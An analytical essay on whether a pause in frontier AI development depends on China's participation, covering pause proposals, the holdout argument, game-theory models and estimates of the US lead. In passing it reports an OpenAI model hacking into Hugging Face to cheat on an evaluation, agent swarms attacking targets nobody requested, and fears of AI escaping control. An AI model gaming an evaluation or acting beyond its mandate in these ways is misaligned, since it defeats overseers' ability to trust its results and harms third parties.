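# Does an AI pause depend on China?

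## What an AI pause would be and why China comes into it

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed stop to training AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and, more recently, AI company staff have proposed pauses or slowdowns, mostly because they fear that developers are building systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. The most common objection is that China would not stop, so an American pause would lose the United States its lead without protecting anyone. But the proposals differ in who they would apply to, and some would require nothing of China.

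### What would stop, and who is in a position to stop it

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. A pause stops training above the chosen level but leaves existing systems in use. A restriction on release is different because a company can keep training its next model while the restriction lasts. Fortune (2026) reports one such case, in which Anthropic, a leading American AI company, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls and then restored access.

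Proposals for a pause usually target frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A government can define which training runs to cover by setting a threshold of capability, which someone has to test or judge, or a threshold of compute, which only has to be counted. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). For example, if a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A pause could forbid runs above some such figure. Governments would need to revise the figure periodically because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of arithmetic.

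Only American and Chinese companies now train models at or near the frontier. This takes huge numbers of advanced chips, a lot of electricity, a research staff that few companies can assemble, and investors willing to pay for it all. Companies elsewhere train capable models, but they trail the leaders in both countries. Estimates of the gap between those leaders are disputed. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, a report for Euronews, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That is one score at one date and does not translate into months of lead, but it does make it hard to treat China as a bystander.

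Many Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Hajdari compares an open-weight model to a recipe printed in full, and a closed model such as ChatGPT to a dish that people can order only at the restaurant. This matters for a pause because a company can withdraw its closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model already on machines around the world. China is therefore relevant to a pause both because it might train the next frontier model and because its developers release models that nobody could recall under a later agreement.

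### Four things called a pause

The simplest version is a unilateral American pause, in which the US government would order companies under its jurisdiction to stop training above the threshold, regardless of what China did. A single company that halts its own work does the same thing on a smaller scale.

A stop among the allies would add the states aligned with the United States on AI and chip policy. Few of them have a frontier developer to restrain, but their membership would keep American companies from moving their training runs to a friendly country. Some of these states also hold parts of the chip supply chain that China cannot easily replace. A Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the best chips. Allies that had stopped could use their control over this supply to slow China's AI development without its consent.

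A mutual stop is the only version of a pause that requires China to sign an agreement. The United States and China would both halt for a fixed period or until they met some condition, and each would want a way to check that the other had stopped.

Pacing means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping. A country could pace alone, with its allies, or together with its rival. The idea predates the term. By early 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. A country that paces alone loses less ground than one that stops. If China kept its speed, it would gain twelve months on America if America stopped for a year, and six if America spent that year at half speed.

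### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

The modern debate starts with an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published it on 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but the labs went on training. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute's staff explained that they wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, but not a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. "All AI labs" implicitly included Chinese labs, but the letter did not name China or propose any way to get it to take part.

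Three years later, a more modest call came from employees of the frontier developers. They published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text with 1,224 signatures; another blogger, Willison, soon afterwards reported 1,324. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued the China question in his own essays, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one rough tally, about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but a much larger share of their best-known people did.

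The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the option would exist if the world needed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a halt or a pause. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft. thezvi defended it, arguing that people who disagree about the danger, or about whether it is time to act, could all sign.

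The signers did not directly ask anything of China. But they assumed that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the tools are unlikely to serve their purpose without some understanding with Beijing. One of the reactions thezvi collected was that coordination could start with just the United States and China, and other countries would follow. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, warned that the groups that would have to work out the details may not engage until the American or Chinese government treats pacing as at least a possibility.

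Seventeen Democratic senators wrote to President Trump on 23 September 2026, the day before his planned summit with Xi Jinping. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), the senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, urged him to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models, and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes the request as a mutual slowdown or a temporary pause, so the senators were also open to slowing development without stopping it. They called for "technological verification" of any agreement, according to passages quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, and cited the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow as a precedent.

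This proposal would require the most from China, which would take on duties equal to America's. But the senators wrote that stronger safeguards at home should go ahead while the governments talked. Their party had no single policy. IANS notes that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was at the same time pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The US could combine the two approaches by offering to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement, but China would have less reason to sign if it expected the restrictions to stay regardless.

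Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, the usual name for AI far beyond human ability. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had rules in place. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals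 who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists the means as international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. China would thus be invited to join, and if it declined, the United States would try to keep it from building superintelligence. Sanders also urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban, but the domestic pause would begin without China. Casar acknowledged, in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to set safety commitments by its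 own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address what happens if Chinese companies carry on.

Sanders took his case for a pause to the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, calling AI a "national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he spoke after Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, he demanded that Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His bill is still the source for what he would ask of other countries. He plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026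 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a veto by Trump, who told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

### China as a holdout

A holdout is a party whose refusal to join would defeat an agreement's purpose or lead the others to abandon it. AI companies already worry about holdouts among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI development may soon need to slow down, and that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two rivals does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had slowed down together.

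Within one country, a government can break this pattern by binding every company at once. No authority above the United States and China could do the same for them, which is why a debate about American labs so quickly becomes a debate about China. Chinese officials weighing a pause would likewise have to treat the United States as the possible holdout. This reasoning assumes that the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, but a government that feared losing control of its own systems more than it feared coming second would have reason to stop whatever the other did.

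The definition of a holdout covers two ways a pause can fail. China might keep training and cause the outcome the pause was meant to prevent. Or Washington might abandon the pause because it was unwilling to let its lead shrink, even if Chinese progress did not cause that outcome. The first depends on the purpose of the pause and on how fast China can advance without American models to learn from, while the second depends on politics. A halt that lasts until a regulator has written its rules would also fail under different conditions from a ban meant to be permanent and worldwide. The same question therefore applies to a unilateral stop, an allied stop, a mutual stop and pacing: would it fail if China stayed out, and if so, in which of these two ways and how soon?

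## The argument that a pause without China would hand China the lead

People who oppose a pause because of China usually put the case in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it takes four premises:

1. China would go on training more capable models while the United States paused.
2. Chinese developers would overtake the American ones before the pause ended.
3. A Chinese lead would do grave harm to the United States and to other countries.
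4. That harm would be worse than the danger a pause would reduce.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. Someone who thinks China is too far behind to overtake within six months can accept the other three and still support a six-month pause. Another person can accept that China would overtake and still want to stop, because they think advanced AI may well kill everyone. People who make the argument differ in how many of the premises they defend.

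### Who makes it, and in what form

President Trump gave the shortest version of the argument in September 2026, when he rejected AI executives' calls for a slowdown. He said that the United States was ahead and had to stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, who cites Reuters. The slogan assumes that losing would be harmful and leaves out any danger from AI itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is right. But Trump's trade policy is milder than the slogan, since he would have little reason to consider selling China advanced chips if he thought everything depended on winning. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he has kept export controls on the most advanced chips while remaining open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200s.

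Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites Bessent with approval.

Amodei's version of the argument is the most developed, although he wants AI to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays, Amodei (2026) recalled that he had seen little sense in the pause proposals of 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take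 over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

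If the democracies slow down without China, American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed by more, Chinese projects that kept their pace would pull ahead. NDTV notes that he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". He therefore asked for tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, which he thinks could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to Kumari.

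In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns China. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

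Instead of a pause, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary from Diario TI, describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Regulators could also block the training of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. If safety research fell behind and a regulator used that power on every company at once, the result would amount to a pause. Amodei therefore seems to object to a general halt, and much less to stopping particular models until someone can show that they are safe.

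His two essays are hard to reconcile on timing. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept its pace, a one-year American delay in reaching those critical levels would use up the whole lead even at his highest estimate, and a two-year delay would exceed it. American developers could take the extra time he wants and stay ahead only if export controls first widened their lead or China slowed down too.

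### Whether China would carry on

It is hard to dispute that China would continue developing AI during a pause that required nothing of it. Its developers would be gaining on rivals who had stopped, and no agreement would require them to stop too. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's first essay showed no sign of a matching slowdown. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the essay a move "to blunt China's AI advance".

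In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why China isn't already slowing AI research, given how readily its government uses force against anything it considers harmful. Chinese leaders may not think the danger is great, or they may worry about it but see no point in slowing down while America races. China's present behaviour fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington offered to stop as well.

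That offer is the subject of Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a transparent and enforceable agreement under which both countries pause. The opponent replies that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause, and repeats this each time the supporter explains that the pause would be mutual. Alexander complains that opponents keep refuting a proposal that almost nobody makes. He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China signs. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, who wants major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, in large enough numbers that no country falls behind by stopping. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and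 China, then everyone else.

Alexander is right that most campaigners do not want a unilateral pause, but "almost nobody" is now too strong. He invited critics to name someone who does, and Sanders and Casar are a fair answer, because their bill would impose a domestic halt without waiting for China. The argument about China therefore applies to a real proposal.

An opponent of a mutual pause has to argue that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat, rather than assume that it would keep developing AI. Alexander accepts that both are serious worries. But he thinks that China has more reason than America to want a pause, because it is behind, and that the two countries could monitor each other's data centres less intrusively than nuclear inspectors have worked in the past.

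Amodei is more doubtful. According to Kumari, he ranks possible agreements by difficulty. Bans on particular dangerous uses of AI are the easiest, followed by joint testing for acute risks, a global standards body and limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A broad slowdown would be much harder, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. Any deal would therefore need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that breaking them could not give the cheater an existential military advantage. This is a better objection to a mutual pause than the usual one. Inspectors could in principle meet it, but they could not help a country that had stopped alone.

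It is unclear how much China matters to Amodei's own conclusion. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes Amodei's remark about authoritarian states to refer to a pause that China does not join. The blogger asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not, because of AI's benefits and his confidence that companies can build it safely. If so, Chinese participation would remove one of Amodei's three reasons without changing his answer.

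### Whether China would overtake in time

Whether China would overtake America during a pause depends on how far behind China starts, how long the pause lasts, and how fast China can move when nobody is ahead of it. Suppose, for illustration, that America leads by nine months. After a six-month pause, America would still be three months ahead even if Chinese developers never slowed down. After an eighteen-month pause, America would be nine months behind if Chinese developers could keep up the same speed once they were in front.

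There is reason to doubt that Chinese companies could take the lead during a pause, and some of it comes from Anthropic. In a May 2026 policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that access to advanced chips is the critical bottleneck. It cites an analysis, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, which projects that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the frontier partly to smuggled chips and to American compute that Chinese companies use through data centres abroad.

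American officials and developers also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training models on the outputs of American ones. If distillation explains much of China's progress, an American halt would slow China too, because there would be no stronger American models to copy. Chinese developers might catch up quickly and then find it much harder to move ahead. Amodei's critics could use this against him, since the more he credits Chinese progress to American chips and models, the less he can expect China to race ahead without them. thezvi also distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows if it is judged by whether China could push the frontier much further by itself.

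Chinese companies have become good at getting more from limited hardware. Kumari, drawing on reporting by Fortune, describes methods that reduce the computing a model needs, and Chinese models that handle about 75% of one platform's engineering tasks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. This is evidence of efficiency on ordinary work, and the same reporting says American models are better at the most complex tasks. But a country that invents such methods is doing more than copying, and might keep improving even with no leader to follow.

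The United States could regain a lead it lost during a pause. The same article cites a White House report that puts 74% of the world's compute in the United States, and those chips would be available for training again as soon as the pause ended. Recovery would be much less certain if AI systems had begun to build their successors by then, because a Chinese lead of a few months could grow while the United States tried to catch up. The premise is therefore weak against a pause of six months and much stronger against one of several years. Under a permanent ban, such as the one Sanders and Casar want for superintelligence, it would be hard to deny that China would eventually overtake the United States if nothing stopped it.

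### What harm a Chinese lead would do

Amodei argues that Chinese projects would risk building AI systems whose goals nobody controls, a danger he says American companies are carefully preventing. He adds that even if the projects avoided this, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument more asserted than demonstrated. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model at mathematics while the other had more AI at work in its factories and hospitals. A lead of a few points on a general benchmark would not let either country do anything to the other. A system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that defenders could not detect or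 recover from would matter far more. He adds that drones require minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units to use them, as well as AI.

The point about drones may support Amodei's argument as much as it weakens it. If China already had strong manufacturing and robotics, a better model might be what it lacked. Bauschard's questions are still the right ones because, unlike Trump's slogan and Bessent's warning, they distinguish a Chinese lead that would matter a great deal from one that would last only until the next American release.

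Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that the American companies are not carefully preventing it either. OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. This objection weakens the claim that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, but it does not show that a Chinese developer in the lead would be safe. If both countries are careless, that is a reason to want both to stop.

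An American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed that American companies were close to AI of human-level generality. Chinese leaders would think they were about to lose their chance to act. American leaders might reason the same way about a Chinese lead, so this is a reason against either country getting far ahead.

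Several critics suspect that people who warn of a Chinese lead stand to gain from the warning. Shultz argues that distillation, which Amodei presents as a security threat, is really a commercial threat. NDTV reports that cheap Chinese models threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI, and rules against distillation would protect both companies. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens Anthropic's view of the contest to religious dogma, held with more confidence than the facts support. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says in Common Dreams that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

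These are good reasons to check the companies' claims about China against other sources, but a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it. The suspicion also fits some of the facts badly. A company that used China only as an excuse to go faster would not ask Congress for a speed limit, or delay its next model by six weeks as Anthropic has done. Trump and Bessent also make the argument about China, and they do not sell AI models.

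### Whether that harm outweighs the danger

The remaining premise is a comparison that can be written as an inequality. Let *c* be the amount by which an American pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which it would raise the chance of Chinese domination. If a catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as domination, the pause is worth having when *k* × *c* is greater than *d*. For example, if a catastrophe would be five times as bad and pausing would add 20 percentage points to the chance of domination, the pause would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 4 points. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that someone can take Chinese domination very seriously and still favour a pause.

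Amodei evidently thinks *c* is small, since he believes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks very small without stopping. thezvi finds no explanation in the November essay for this belief, or for Amodei's confidence that Anthropic would notice if it were false. Amodei also has to reconcile the belief with his September warning about what a misaligned swarm could do within a year.

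Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction. Amodei warns that AI in general could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will keep obeying the government that owns them. An AI that nobody controls would harm whoever built it along with everyone else, so anyone who expects AI to escape control has no reason to think a Chinese company would gain by building it first.

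Amodei's first route to harm already contains a good answer to this. If an uncontrolled Chinese system would harm everyone, it would harm Americans even if they had paused. An American halt that left China racing might only move the disaster to another country and delay it slightly, in which case *c* would be close to zero however dangerous the technology was. Greater danger therefore makes a pause more valuable if China joins it, but makes pausing alone less reassuring.

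The benefit of a unilateral pause would depend partly on how researchers used the time. Amodei says developers can adopt one another's safety techniques once someone publishes them. If Chinese companies adopted what American researchers learned during the pause, Chinese models would become less dangerous. The pause would also help if Chinese developers slowed down because they had no new American models to copy. Neither effect is certain, but the case for a unilateral pause depends on at least one of them.

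### Why a close race might favour a truce

Warnings about China usually increase when a Chinese company catches up. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model, which matched recent American models such as OpenAI's o1. Many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) drew the opposite conclusion.

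In one analogy, two people can run a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, may sensibly run. But if both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should, because neither can be confident of surviving. Likewise, two countries that are roughly equal in AI should each take seriously the risk that the other will permanently dominate it. The more they dislike that risk, the more they should prefer an arrangement in which neither wins.

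If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, each government would worry that the other was continuing in secret. Goldstein and Salib suggest a jointly run laboratory that stays at the frontier, so that both countries get the most powerful systems at about the same time. They point to the inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, but admit that those inspections have broken down. Their proposal is also for shared development rather than a pause, so it would preserve the balance of power but would not in itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

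More importantly, they concede that a country already ahead has good reason to push harder in a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, AI that is 5% better than the rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. A country near a tie gains little by pushing. They expect momentum if AI starts to speed up its own improvement or economic growth. Amodei says that the self-improvement has begun. If he is right, and the United States is some months ahead, their reasoning gives Washington a motive to keep going.

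The size of the gap therefore creates a difficulty for both sides of the debate. If China is close behind, it would overtake America sooner during a unilateral pause, but America also has more to gain from a truce. Opponents of a pause who say that China is about to catch up should explain why they would not rather negotiate. If China is far behind, America could pause briefly and keep its lead, but it has less reason to give up that lead in a deal. Supporters who say that the lead is comfortable should explain why Washington would agree to one.

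### Two versions of the race

A simple game shows how much the choice between pausing and racing depends on the value of winning. Suppose the United States and China must each make that choice without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the country making the choice.

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10 | 0 |
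| **Race** | 6 | 3 |

Both countries do best if both pause. Racing alone brings a lead, but also a serious chance of losing control of the resulting AI, so it is worth only 6. If both race, both face that danger and neither dominates. A country that pauses while the other races gets nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that the other country pauses. Pausing is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*, so pausing is the better choice when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. At a 50% chance, pausing is worth 5 and racing 4.5. At a 30% chance, pausing is worth 3 and racing 3.9. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Whether both countries are pausing or both are racing, neither gains by changing course alone. Two governments that would each prefer a mutual pause can therefore still end up in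 a race because they do not trust each other enough.

If the value of racing alone rises from 6 to 12 and the other values stay the same, racing is worth 12*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 9*p*, which is greater than the 10*p* from pausing for every value of *p*. Even a country that was certain the other would pause would do better to race, because it would get 12 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 3 each, although they could have had 10 each by pausing. Reassurance about the other's intentions would not change that. The game changes when the value of racing alone reaches 10, the value of a mutual pause.

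The disputes over the four premises are largely about these numbers. Someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins values racing alone above 10, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own system values it well below that. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Trump's refusal to slow down by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, in effect offering to raise the value of a mutual pause for one of the players.

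If China would not overtake during the pause, pausing alone is worth more than 0. If it is worth 2 in the first game, pausing is the better choice once the chance that the other side pauses exceeds one in five. The payoff of 3 when both countries race is lower if a race would probably end in catastrophe. If that payoff is 0 and pausing alone is also worth 0, any chance that the other side will pause is enough to make pausing the better choice. If it is below 0, a country should pause even if it knows that the other will race.

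Inspectors could also change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a cheater who is caught in time gets only 3, because the other country starts racing again. Cheating on a mutual pause is then worse than keeping to it if the chance of being caught exceeds about 22%. If the incentive to defect is enormous, as Amodei fears, the payoff for undetected cheating would be much larger than 12. If it were 100, inspectors would have to catch about 93% of cheating.

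The game leaves out that real governments act more than once, can slow down by degrees and have companies to control. But it shows that supporters and opponents of a mutual pause argue from different assumptions. Supporters tend to assume a stag hunt and ask how to build trust, while opponents assume a prisoner's dilemma and regard trust as naive. Which side is right depends mainly on how dangerous each government believes the technology would be to a country that won the race, so facts about China cannot settle the question.

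The two governments may value racing alone differently. Suppose it is worth 12 to Washington and 6 to Beijing, while a joint pause is worth 10 to each. Washington will race whatever it expects Beijing to do. Beijing would pause with a partner it trusted, but it can see that Washington will race, so it races too and gets 3 instead of the 0 it would get by pausing alone. The United States is therefore the holdout, and both governments end up worse off than if they had paused together.

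## How long the United States and its allies could slow down before China caught up

The United States and its allies could use their lead over China to slow down. In early 2025, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own AI safe. He hoped export controls would create such a lead, but said the attempt might be futile. Most recent estimates put the lead at between four months and a year, which leaves much less time for slowing down. How long the lead would last also depends on how fast China moves while the allies slow down.

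### How many months behind Chinese models are

Researchers express the lead in months by working out how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. This is difficult because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely get the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to make the comparison. Matching a Chinese model with the American model that scored just above it makes the gap look too short, and using the one just below makes it look too long. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

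Epoch AI, a research institute, compares American and Chinese AI models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Because that average covers several years, it may not describe the latest models.

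The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). The tests covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

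CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

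DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American ones released only two months earlier. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more believable, because the centre chose its tests before it saw any results and included some that developers could not have trained for. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects CAISI of a political agenda and disputes its finding that the gap is widening. The index kept by Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm, showed a roughly constant gap. This disagreement is about the trend and does not undermine the eight-month estimate.

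Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates a shorter lag. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But the estimate covers only cyber tasks, so it is a poor guide to the overall lead.

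A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in what models can do. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), this benchmark gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models achieved the most severe kind of attack, which gives full control of the target, on 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the American models 28.5. The Decoder considers these results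 consistent with UK AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag.

Epoch AI estimates how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. This is different from the American lead over China, because American companies also publish open-weight models, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, has kept its large Qwen 4 model closed. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the open-weight models have been four months behind on average. The same analysis puts the average gap at 8 index points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI calculates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. Both estimates can be right, because when a closed model makes a sudden jump, the gap in points grows at once, but the gap in months grows only as time passes.

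The 2.7% gap between US and Chinese models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index is a difference in scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) treats it as near parity. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. The size of such a gap depends on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition and 34 behind on rewriting software in another programming language.

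In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Amodei said American developers are "rarely more than" six to 12 months ahead. Other estimates from the second half of 2026 are near the lower end of that range. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged that model to be at least four months behind, with six as the median guess. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It suggested the gap could grow to nine months.

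An estimate of the American lead made in the week of a big release can be badly wrong. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, so for four months its real lead was longer than outsiders could measure. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. The best-supported estimate of the lead is six to eight months, and most of the calculations below use six.

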